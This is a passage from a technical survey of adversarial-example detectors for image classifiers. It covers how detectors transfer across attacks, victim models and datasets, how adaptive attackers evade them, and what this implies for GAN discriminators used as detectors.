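Finally, the attacker may know the victim model's weights (a white-box attack) or only be able to send it images and see its outputs (a black-box attack). Either kind of attacker may also know about the detector. The results below are for attackers who don't try to evade the detector.

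### Two meanings of transfer

Detector transfer is how well a detector built for one attack scenario works in another. Many papers instead use "transferability" to mean whether an attack computed for one victim model also fools a different one. An attack can transfer well between models and still be easy to detect. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) gives an example.

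They ran PGD against 11 models that analyse street scenes. Six models draw boxes around objects and five trace the objects' outlines. An attack on one of the box-drawing models lowered its mean average precision, a measure of how accurately it finds objects, from 30.2 to 0.18. The same altered images lowered the score of an outlining model from 19.8 to 1.5. The two models shared a backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features. The score of a box-drawing model with a different backbone fell much less, from 31.8 to 17.0.

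The detector of Chen and colleagues compares the outputs of a box-drawing model and an outlining model. It counts an object as consistent if both models find it in the same place and give it the same label. If the models find $N_1$ and $N_2$ objects, of which $M$ are consistent, the score is the harmonic mean of $M/N_1$ and $M/N_2$, which simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2M}{N_1+N_2}$$

For example, if the models find 10 and 8 objects and agree on 6, the score is 0.67. A low score suggests an attack.

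The detector worked best when an attack fooled both models. Pairs of models with similar designs reached an AUROC of 99.9%, because the two models made different mistakes. They detected different numbers of phantom objects, with different labels and sizes. All 30 pairs exceeded 85%. The AUROC also rose as Chen and colleagues increased the size of the perturbation from 1/255 to 16/255.

These results cover many victim models and several perturbation sizes, but almost all of them use one attack method. Chen and colleagues also report that the detector caught a physical patch attack on traffic signs, which is a useful check but not a broad test of transfer between methods.

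### Reading a train-on-one, test-on-another matrix

The standard way to test whether detectors transfer between attack methods is to train one detector on each attack and test every detector on every attack. The results form a matrix with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. The diagonal shows how well each detector does on the attack it was trained on.

The best way to judge transfer is to compare a cell with the diagonal cell in its column. A detector trained on attack A may score badly on attack B because it hasn't learned to detect B, or because B is hard to detect even after training on it. Transfer has failed only in the first case. The matrix need not be symmetric, since a detector trained on A may catch B while one trained on B misses A.

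Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) report the diagonal and one row of such a matrix in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*. For the row, they trained on FGM, which is the same as FGSM when the change to each pixel value is limited separately. They used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Their own detector, the transport detector, looks inside the victim classifier. It was built for residual networks, in which each block $m$ adds a change $r_m(x_m)$ to the current representation of the image:

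$$x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m)$$

For each block, the detector records the average squared size of the change and its direction relative to a fixed vector. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial. The idea is that an adversarial image starts close to images of its true class but must end up close to images of another class, so it must move differently from a clean image at some point.

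Karkar and colleagues compared it with several detectors, including one based on natural scene statistics, which are regularities in the pixel values of ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump and the boundary attack are black-box attacks, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Test attack | Scene statistics, trained on the test attack | Scene statistics, trained on FGM | Transport, trained on the test attack | Transport, trained on FGM |
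|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (repeated FGSM) | 95.0% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| APGD | 94.3% | 92.1% | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| AutoAttack | 88.8% | 51.8% | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| DeepFool | 99.8% | 51.4% | 99.98% | 91.0% |
| CW | 93.9% | 50.8% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 52.1% | 99.9% | 93.0% |
| Boundary attack | 92.1% | 59.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% |

After training on FGM, the scene-statistics detector caught close relatives of FGM but failed to transfer to most other attacks, where it did little better than guessing. The same kind of detector reached 99.8% on DeepFool after training on DeepFool, so the pixel statistics contained the necessary information, but the detector had not learned to use it from FGM.

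The transport detector was trained on the same attack and did far better, so transfer depends on more than the training attack. But on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy on CW fell from 97.0% to 78.2% when Karkar and colleagues trained it on FGM instead of CW.

Karkar and colleagues also found that training the victim classifier to move its representations as little as possible usually made the transport detector better at catching the attack it was trained on, but sometimes made it less accurate on unseen attacks. They suggest that the features of the training attack had become less varied, so the detector learned to recognize a narrower range of attacks.

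### Training on easy and hard attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a fuller matrix in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*. They started from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to represent each image much like its caption. They left most of CLIP unchanged and trained a small added network and an adjustable text prompt to separate clean from adversarial photographs of faces. Because the training used adversarial examples, this is an attack-trained detector, although the paper presents the method as learning the distribution of clean images.

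The matrix covers eight gradient-based attacks. The extract below gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for clean and adversarial images. The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's images that the detector finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right. DIFGSM and TIFGSM are versions of repeated FGSM designed to fool several victim models, and TIPIM is an attack on face recognition.

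| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | DIFGSM | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.4% | 84.4% |
| DIFGSM | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| TIFGSM | 94.6% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| TIPIM | 95.8% | 93.5% | 91.9% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

Zhang and colleagues state that the FGSM-trained detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, but the average over all seven unseen attacks in their matrix is 98.8%. The stated figure seems to leave out the two hardest attacks, TIFGSM and TIPIM, because the other five average about 99.8%.

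Even so, the macro-F1 of 84.4% on TIPIM may understate the detector's performance, because the score depends heavily on the mix of clean and attacked images in the test. Accuracy in the same cell was 94.5%, and the gap between the two figures fits a test set in which only about 7% of the images were clean. If so, the detector missed about 6% of TIPIM images, but these were nearly as numerous as the clean images, so almost half of its "clean" verdicts were wrong. In ordinary use, where attacks are rare, the same detector would almost always be right when it called an image clean.

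Transfer between attacks is not symmetric. The detector trained on FGSM scored 84.4% on TIPIM, while the one trained on TIPIM scored 95.8% on FGSM. This resembles the early report that detectors carry over to weaker attacks, but the hardest attack available is not necessarily the best one to train on. Over the seven unseen attacks, the TIPIM-trained detector averaged 94.0%, with a minimum of 91.9%. The FGSM-trained detector had a higher average, 96.4%, but a lower minimum. Training on DIFGSM did better than either on both measures, with an average of 98.4% and a minimum of 94.1%.

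"Strong" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an attack almost always fools the classifier or that it is hard to detect, and an attack can be one without the other. AutoAttack is very good at fooling classifiers, but several detectors catch it more easily than they catch DeepFool, whose small changes leave less for them to detect.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results on TIPIM to differences between physical and digital attacks, which is doubtful because they produced all eight types digitally. They also ran the experiment with a different limit on the size of the change. In that run, the FGSM-trained detector scored 98.8% on TIPIM, and its lowest score was 93.9%, on TIFGSM. Both experiments used the same attack methods, so the weakness on TIPIM cannot come from the method alone.

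### Changing the victim model

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested changes of attack method and victim model separately. Their detector compares two representations of an image. One comes from the internal features of a neural network. The detector creates the other by rounding each pixel value to a nearby prime number, using a secret bit to choose whether to round up or down. For example, it scales a pixel value of 0.38 to 38, rounds that to the prime 37 or 41, and scales the result back to 0.37 or 0.41.

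The detector looks at an image's neighbours in both representations and measures how differently they are arranged. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which can compare sets of points that lie in different spaces:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_\gamma \sum_{x,x',y,y'} \big|d_X(x,x') - d_Y(y,y')\big|^2\,\gamma(x,y)\,\gamma(x',y')$$

Here $\gamma$ matches points in one space with points in the other, and $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the distances within each space. The result is small if points that are close in one space can be matched with points that are close in the other. Kaul and colleagues expect an attack to disturb the two representations differently. They calculate six numbers of this general kind for each image and train a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two classes, to separate clean from adversarial images.

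After training on both FGSM and PGD, the detector had an accuracy of 97.5% on CW, 93.5% on Square, 95.5% on a spatial attack and 95% on patches. It transferred well to quite different methods, although training on two attacks is an easier setting than training on one. But the reported figures also imply a false positive rate of roughly 5% to 12%, if the test sets held equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

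Kaul and colleagues then trained detectors on attacks against ResNet-18 and tested them on attacks against FNet, a network with a different design. Their own detector's accuracy was between 87% and 98%. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of clean images, relative to how widely the clean features vary. Its accuracy on new attack methods was between 71% and 91% when they targeted ResNet-18, but only between 51% and 64% when the same methods targeted FNet. Changing the victim model lowered its accuracy more than changing the attack method did.

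Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect of the victim model in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. They tested two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one tuned separately for each attack and one with no knowledge of the test attack. For each classifier, the two versions scored the same on FGSM, which suggests that the second was tuned on FGSM.

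With ResNet-34 as the victim, the version without knowledge of the test attack had an AUROC of 91.9% on FGSM and 13.1% on PGD. On PGD, it usually ranked the clean image as more suspicious than the adversarial one, the same kind of reversal as in the example with three traces. Tuning on PGD raised that AUROC to 91.5%, so the features did contain useful information. With ConvNeXt-Tiny as the victim, the version without that knowledge scored 96.5% on FGSM and 98.3% on PGD. Transfer therefore depended on the victim, even with the same type of detector and the same two attacks.

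### Detectors with no training attack

The main detector of Krakover and colleagues does not require choosing an attack to train on. It uses CLIP to compare an image with ten captions, such as "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It finds the direction in which the ten similarities vary most across 200 clean images, and uses that direction to combine a new image's similarities into one score.

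Across four victim classifiers, the AUROC was between about 94% and 99.8% on FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square, but only between 63% and 86% on CW and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the changed pixels with the edges in the original image. Changes made by CW and DeepFool tended to follow the edges, while those made by the other attacks looked more like random noise. CLIP responds strongly to noise, so it has more difficulty detecting changes that blend in with an object's outline.

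This detector was not trained on any attack, but it suits some attacks much better than others, and attacks also influenced its design. Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by hand based on how well they worked on a validation set, and used clean and adversarial images to compare ways of combining the similarities. For one of the four classifiers, the validation scores of the chosen method are identical to the final results, so those results are not an independent test. The results for the other three classifiers, however, show a similar pattern.

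### Changing the data

Few of these experiments change only the data. Karkar and colleagues tested on several datasets but trained a new detector for each. Their results still show that data can affect how well a detector carries over to new attacks. After training on FGM, the scene-statistics detector was 51.4% accurate on DeepFool with CIFAR-10 and 72.8% accurate with Tiny-ImageNet. The victim model also differed, so the data may not be the only cause.

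Adversarial examples can be much easier to detect in some kinds of data, such as medical images. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues studied retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Smaller changes were enough to fool medical classifiers than classifiers of ordinary photographs, but simple detectors that used the classifier's internal features reached an AUROC above 98% on every attack tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacks disturb large areas outside the lesion, which produces features that clean images rarely have.

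If several attacks disturb the same features, a detector trained on one of them has a good chance of catching the others. But high scores on every attack don't show transfer if a separate detector was trained for each one. The four attacks in the study are also similar, since all are white-box attacks that use gradients and limit the largest change to any pixel value.

A change of data can also make the threshold a poor fit even when the detector still ranks images well. Kaul and colleagues tested their detector on attacks against two vision-language models, using photographs of food and everyday objects. In many tests the AUROC was 99% but the accuracy was only 87% to 90%. If clean and adversarial scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 95% at that AUROC. So the ranking may have carried over better than the threshold, which an operator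 could reset using clean images from the new setting.

### Which differences predict failure

The name of the attack method doesn't reliably predict whether a detector will carry over. The scene-statistics detector caught APGD after training on FGM but failed on AutoAttack, even though APGD is one of AutoAttack's components and both had the same limit on the size of the change. Karkar and colleagues used different software for the two attacks, which may have contributed to the difference, but they don't explain it.

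The attacker's knowledge of the victim model doesn't reliably predict whether a detector will catch the attack either. Square is a black-box attack, yet the CLIP detector catches it nearly as well as white-box attacks such as PGD. HopSkipJump is also a black-box attack, and the scene-statistics detector missed it while the transport detector caught most examples. The attacker's knowledge affects which changes they can make to an image, but the detector receives only the resulting image.

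The size of the change has a more consistent effect, at least in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where larger changes were easier to detect. But size does not explain why two attacks with the same size limit can give such different results.

The best predictor of transfer seems to be whether the new attack leaves the same kind of trace in the features the detector measures. This would explain why the CLIP detector has trouble with changes that follow edges, and why changing the victim model can ruin a detector that relies on the victim's internal features. It also fits the different results of the scene-statistics and transport detectors, which were trained on the same attack but measured different things. However, this explanation is easier to apply after an experiment than before it, because a designer would have to measure a new attack's traces to make a prediction, and could test the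 detector instead.

The ranking of these factors is tentative because no experiment here varies every part of the scenario separately for the same detector. The results do show that detectors built for one attack don't always work poorly on others. Some lose almost all their accuracy on an unfamiliar attack, while others lose only a few percentage points.

### From these detectors to GAN discriminators

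None of the detectors in these experiments is a GAN discriminator. The case for applying their results to discriminators is strongest for attack-trained detectors, because the formula for the optimal discriminator also holds for them, with the detector's input features in place of pixels. The detector of Zhang and colleagues estimates the ratio in this formula using the usual classification loss, and a random forest can approximate it with the votes of its trees. A support vector machine learns a boundary between the same two classes without estimating the ratio.

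A discriminator trained on attacks therefore has the same weakness and may miss a new attack that leaves different traces. The scene-statistics detector's failure shows that this can happen with real attacks, not only invented examples.

The size of the failure does not carry over in the same way. A discriminator trained from scratch on pixels lacks the features that CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, so it may do worse than the good results of Zhang and colleagues suggest. But a generator adds fakes that no attack would produce, and Kong and Ramanan's comparison of GAN discriminators with plain classifiers suggests that these may help.

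The argument is weaker for detectors without a training attack. The CLIP detector and the consistency check do not estimate this ratio, so they provide little evidence about how a clean-trained discriminator would perform. The AC-GAN detector is more relevant because it uses a discriminator, but its results against FGSM and CW cover only small pixel changes.

A more direct test would train two copies of the same discriminator network on one attack, one with a generator's fakes added and one without, and run both on the same unseen attacks. Any difference in their results would show how much the generator contributes to detector transfer.

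## Attackers who know about the detector

In the transfer experiments, every adversarial example came from an attack on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about a detector can look for an image that fools the classifier and also gets a low suspicion score.

### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers by what they know about the detector:

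- An unaware attacker attacks the classifier and doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how its designers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data.
- A fully informed attacker also has the detector's parameters and can compute its score for any image.

An attacker with partial knowledge of the detector can train a copy of it on similar data, design images that evade the copy, and try them on the original. An adaptive attacker uses partial or full knowledge of the detector to get past both it and the classifier.

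### What a matrix of attacks leaves out

Training a detector on one attack and testing it on others measures how well it works only against attackers who don't know about it, however many attacks are included. Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photograph stay within the size limit and fool the classifier, and the detector flags 990 of them. An attack that ignores the detector produces one of the 1,000, and if all are equally likely, the detector catches it 99% of the time. A fully informed attacker searches for one of the ten that the detector misses. Testing more attacks samples more of the 1,000 versions, but it doesn't measure how hard those ten are to find.

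A matrix can also understate how often its attacks succeed when combined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on how defences fail, recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each image, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. If a detector catches 95% of the images from each of eight attacks and its misses are independent, at least one attack gets past it on about 34% of images.

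An attack scenario includes what the attacker knows, so a detector that catches every attack in a matrix may still suit only the scenario in which nobody tries to evade it. This supports the design claim even for detectors that transfer well between attack methods.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner used versions of their own CW attack to test ten detectors from seven recent papers, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ten included the binary classifier of Gong, Wang and Ku and the detector network of Metzen and colleagues, but no GAN discriminator.

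The table gives results for five of the ten. The last two columns show the average $L_2$ size of the change, first for an attack on a classifier without the detector and then for a fully informed attack that gets past both the classifier and the detector.

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacks caught | Change without detector | Change to evade detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
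| Separate binary classifier | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network attached to inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of internal features | MNIST | most | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random switching-off of units | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple data. Even against attackers unaware of the detector, six were much less effective than their designers had believed, because the designers had tested them on weaker attacks. The detector network attached to the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM, but did far worse on the CW attack.

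One detector depended on a peculiarity of MNIST. It used principal component analysis, which describes images by directions ordered from most to least variation, and flagged adversarial examples because they vary unusually in the last directions. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the digits. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero in clean MNIST images, but the attacks gave them small positive values. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference in these directions.

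The detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network, held up best. It runs the classifier many times with different units missing and flags images whose predictions vary too much. On CIFAR-10, evading it took a change about five times as large as usual, but still imperceptible, with an $L_2$ size of 1.1. The first fully informed attack on this detector failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the images. An attack with a better objective then succeeded 98% of the time. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence, since the attacker may have chosen a poor objective.

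Withholding the detector's parameters from the attacker helped little. An attacker who trained a copy of the classifier with an extra class on a separate half of the data fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The AC-GAN detector trained on clean data also failed against a fully informed attacker with no limit on the size of the change.

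Carlini and Wagner concluded that detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective. A discriminator is such a network, so this finding counts against using one as a detector. But the networks they tested had been trained only on attacks against the classifier, not on attacks against the detector itself.

### GAT and its re-evaluation

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019) included such attacks in training. Their method, which they first called generative adversarial training in *GAT*, trains one detector per class. The detector $D_k$ should give high scores to clean images of class $k$ and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them to raise the score. In the form of a GAN objective, this is

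$$\max_{D_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_k}\big[\log D_k(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{-k}}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\log\big(1-D_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the distribution of clean images of class $k$, $p_{-k}$ is that of all other classes, and $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\epsilon$. The inner minimum is reached at the change that raises the detector's score most. Searching for this change replaces a GAN's generator, so GAT has no generator network despite its name.

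Smutny's discriminator for the digit 4 scored 9s higher than 4s. GAT avoids this fault because its detector for 4 has trained on altered 9s that the victim classifier labels as 4s.

Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The generative version has no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low.

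The usual measure for such systems is robust accuracy, the share of images on which an attack fails because the system labels the altered image correctly or rejects it. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy under the paper's own adaptive attack was 30% for the integrated version and 55% for the generative version.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated the method under its later name, asymmetrical adversarial training. They initially expected it to withstand their attacks, because its design was simple and its developers "seemed to have done everything right". But they found that the original attack used part of its limited perturbation to raise the scores of detectors that did not affect the outcome. A better attack objective reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for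 the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one.

The generative version therefore did worse than an ordinary classifier with PGD adversarial training, which cannot reject inputs. Still, 37% is well above zero, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a stronger attack would lower it much further. Running the attack for longer and from more starting points lowered it by only about one more percentage point.

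The remaining weakness may come from how the detectors are trained. The detectors for the wrong classes learn to give attacked images low scores, but the detector for the right class trains only on clean images. It may therefore give a low score to an attacked image of its own class, which makes it easier for a wrong class to score higher. Training every detector on attacked images might help.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences in their study, including GAT, although nearly all the papers proposing those defences had included some adaptive test. So an adaptive test by a detector's own designers is necessary but often too weak.

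### A GAN discriminator trained on attacks

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) introduces the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), which has a generator. ATD was built for out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging images unlike those in the training data. An attacker can alter a familiar image so that the detector flags it, or an unfamiliar one so that the detector accepts it. This is easier than evading a detector of adversarial examples, because the attacker doesn't also have to fool a classifier. The results are therefore direct evidence about attacks on discriminators, but only indirect evidence about detecting adversarial examples.

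Azizmalayeri and colleagues first tested earlier detectors with PGD attacks on the detection score. Some designers had attacked only the classifier when testing their detectors. One of these detectors, OSAD, had an AUROC of 81.3% under an attack on its classifier but 54.4% under an attack on its detection score.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and changes of up to 8/255. ALOE is an earlier defence that trains a classifier on attacked images from both familiar and unfamiliar data.

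| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, pixels | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN, features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, the best earlier detector reached an AUROC of only 41.5%, which is worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0% means the discriminator scored almost every unfamiliar image as more normal than almost every familiar one. The operator couldn't fix this by reversing the verdicts, because a fully informed attacker would then push the scores the other way.

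The OpenGAN rows matter most here because they concern ordinary GAN discriminators. A discriminator trains against a generator that adapts to it, but this doesn't necessarily make it resist an adaptive attacker. The generator produces its fakes from random numbers and doesn't search for the most harmful small change to a particular image. The attack needs no special technique. *HALO* (2025), a later paper on the same task, attacks ATD by using the discriminator's score in the standard two-class loss.

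ATD adds such attacks to the discriminator's training. Its objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\log \min_{x^*} D(f(x^*))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{x^*} D(f(x^*))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

In the first two terms, $x^*$ is the worst altered version of an image within the size limit. The first term covers familiar images, whose scores the attacker wants to lower, and the second covers real unfamiliar images, whose scores the attacker wants to raise. The function $f$ extracts features with a network that has already been adversarially trained. In the third term, the generator $G$ produces features, which is easier than producing whole images. The weight $\alpha$, set to 0.5, balances real unfamiliar images against generated features.

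Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't attack the generated features. They argue that doing so is unnecessary because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, and attacking these features as well lowered the AUROC.

Much of the robustness comes from the feature extractor. When both kinds of image were attacked, replacing the robust extractor with an ordinarily trained one lowered the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping the robust extractor but training the discriminator without attacks lowered it to 51.1%. The discriminator's adversarial training therefore added about 18 percentage points with the robust extractor, but it gave almost no protection when the attacker could easily manipulate the features.

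ATD also performed better when the attacker knew less. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed FGSM attacks against seven other detectors and tested ATD on the altered images. Its AUROC stayed at 86.5% or higher, even when they attacked both kinds of image.

These are large improvements, but an AUROC of 69.3% is still low. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it was 55.3%, only slightly better than guessing. ATD also needs real unfamiliar images. It uses photographs of food for training and images of house numbers to choose the best version of the discriminator.

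### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that a better design would end these repeated failures. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, and robust classifiers have been very hard to make.

The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust for a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A new classifier can then label any input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

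1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If the system labels $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts $x$. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but

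$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the system's label for $x'$ is correct too. The new classifier is therefore robust for $x$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. Error-correcting codes follow the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier, because the classifier may be impossibly slow. If $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four brightness levels, up or down, in each of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. This gives nine options per number, or about $10^{2931}$ images in all.

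Tramèr checks whether published claims are plausible by comparing a detector's claimed robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ with that of the best known classifiers at $\epsilon/2$. If the detector's figure is far higher, either its designers have made an unannounced breakthrough in classification or the claim is probably wrong. He found this gap in the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors. One paper's figures implied a robust accuracy of at least 56% on CIFAR-10 for $L_2$ changes of size 4, while the best classifier he knew of reached 10% at size 2.

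GAT was among the 12. Its claimed result was at least 90% for $L_2$ changes of size 1.7, while the best classifier reached 66% at half that size. Its claim of 55% at 8/255 under $L_\infty$ would have passed the check, because the best classifier reached about 79% at 4/255. The re-evaluation had shown that this claim was too high as well. The check is therefore useful for flagging suspicious claims, but not as evidence that the remaining claims are correct.

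Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled out that a slow classifier could be much more robust than any fast one, which would make the 12 claims less surprising. He replies that the main limit on robust classifiers seems to be the amount of training data, not computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. It also uses its unlimited computation only to label an image, not to train a better network.

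Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit his view. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, while the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The option to reject inputs therefore added only about four percentage points at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't rule out detectors that work against attackers who don't know about them. It assumes the system handles every altered image within $\epsilon$, and a detector can catch 99% of PGD examples without doing so. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. If the designers meant only that their detectors catch those particular attacks, the theorem gives no reason to doubt them.

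It doesn't cover adversarial patches either, because the usual measure of a patch, its number of adjoining changed pixels, violates the triangle inequality. For example, two small patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but together they don't form one small patch.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

Recent tests of detectors against adaptive attackers have given mixed results, and none of the tests described here used a GAN discriminator. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. Under a fully informed attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector alone kept a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% at a false positive rate of 5%. This falls between the results for the two re-evaluated versions of GAT, although the classifiers and attacks differ.

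Some defences against patches have done better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks easily bypassed the defence SAC but left PAD largely unaffected. DIFFender also resisted fairly well, apparently because its random steps make attacks harder to optimise. This agrees with the 2017 results for dropout, but randomness can also hide a defence's weaknesses during testing.

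Another approach, stateful detection, examines an attacker's sequence of queries instead of judging each image separately. It looks for the many similar images that a black-box attacker usually has to send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS could still evade its detector, but only by adding so much noise that the attack no longer served its purpose. This is the designers' own assessment, and since thirteen defences were broken in 2020, there is reason to wait for independent tests. The method also offers no protection against attackers who have the classifier's weights and can prepare an image without sending any queries.

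*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks reasonably well, but it requires a lot of computation for large models and doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack.

Standards for testing have improved. The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving detectors between networks, uses attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) calls for attacking each detector directly, checking that changes to the input stay within the stated limit, and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that a weak attack doesn't make a detector look strong. Boughdiri and colleagues report no adaptive test of AEGIS, so its detection rates apply only to attackers who don't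 know about the detector.

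## Architectures with several discriminators

If a discriminator suits only one attack, an obvious remedy is to use more than one discriminator. Boughdiri and colleagues name two recent systems, GEUN and FSD-GAN, which they say "integrate multiple discriminative modules", but they still include both in their criticism. Whether extra discriminators help depends on what each of them does, and people use the term "multi-discriminator" for at least four designs:

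- Several discriminators train one generator. Examples are GMAN (generative multi-adversarial network) and D2GAN (dual discriminator GAN), whose designers wanted more stable training or more varied images.
- A committee of discriminators judges each input, usually by a vote.
- Each discriminator covers one class of object, as in GAT and in Smutny's ten discriminators for handwritten digits.
- Each discriminator covers one attack.

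Only the design with one discriminator per attack directly addresses the limits of a detector built for a single attack. The discriminators in a committee may all have trained on the same fakes, and ten discriminators, one for each digit, may all have trained on PGD examples.

GMAN and D2GAN use extra discriminators for a different purpose, to give the generator better feedback, and after training the user keeps the generator. In D2GAN, one discriminator learns to give high scores to real data and the other to generated data. If $p$ and $q$ are again the distributions of real and generated data, the ideal scores are proportional to $p/q$ and $q/p$. Either score determines the other, so in theory a detector gains nothing from having both. Real networks only approximate these scores, and their errors might differ enough for the second score to help a little.

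### FSD-GAN and GEUN

*FSD-GAN* (Ge, Cao and colleagues, 2025) detects face swaps with a hidden pattern called a latent noise fingerprint. The defender first uses a fingerprint generator to add this pattern invisibly to photographs of faces. If somebody later trains a face-swapping model on the protected photographs, the swapped faces it produces also carry the fingerprint. A fingerprint discriminator then checks whether a picture contains it.

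The abstract mentions only this one discriminator. Another module, which plays no part in detection, produces fake faces during training and might contain its own discriminator. Ge and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy on their own dataset.

The FSD-GAN paper describes its system as immune to the evolution of face swap attacks. Most deepfake detectors look for flaws that a particular swapping method leaves in a picture, and they stop working once the method's developers remove those flaws. FSD-GAN relies on a fingerprint that doesn't depend on such flaws. In this respect it is less tied to one attack method than the criticism in the AEGIS paper suggests, although it detects only face swaps.

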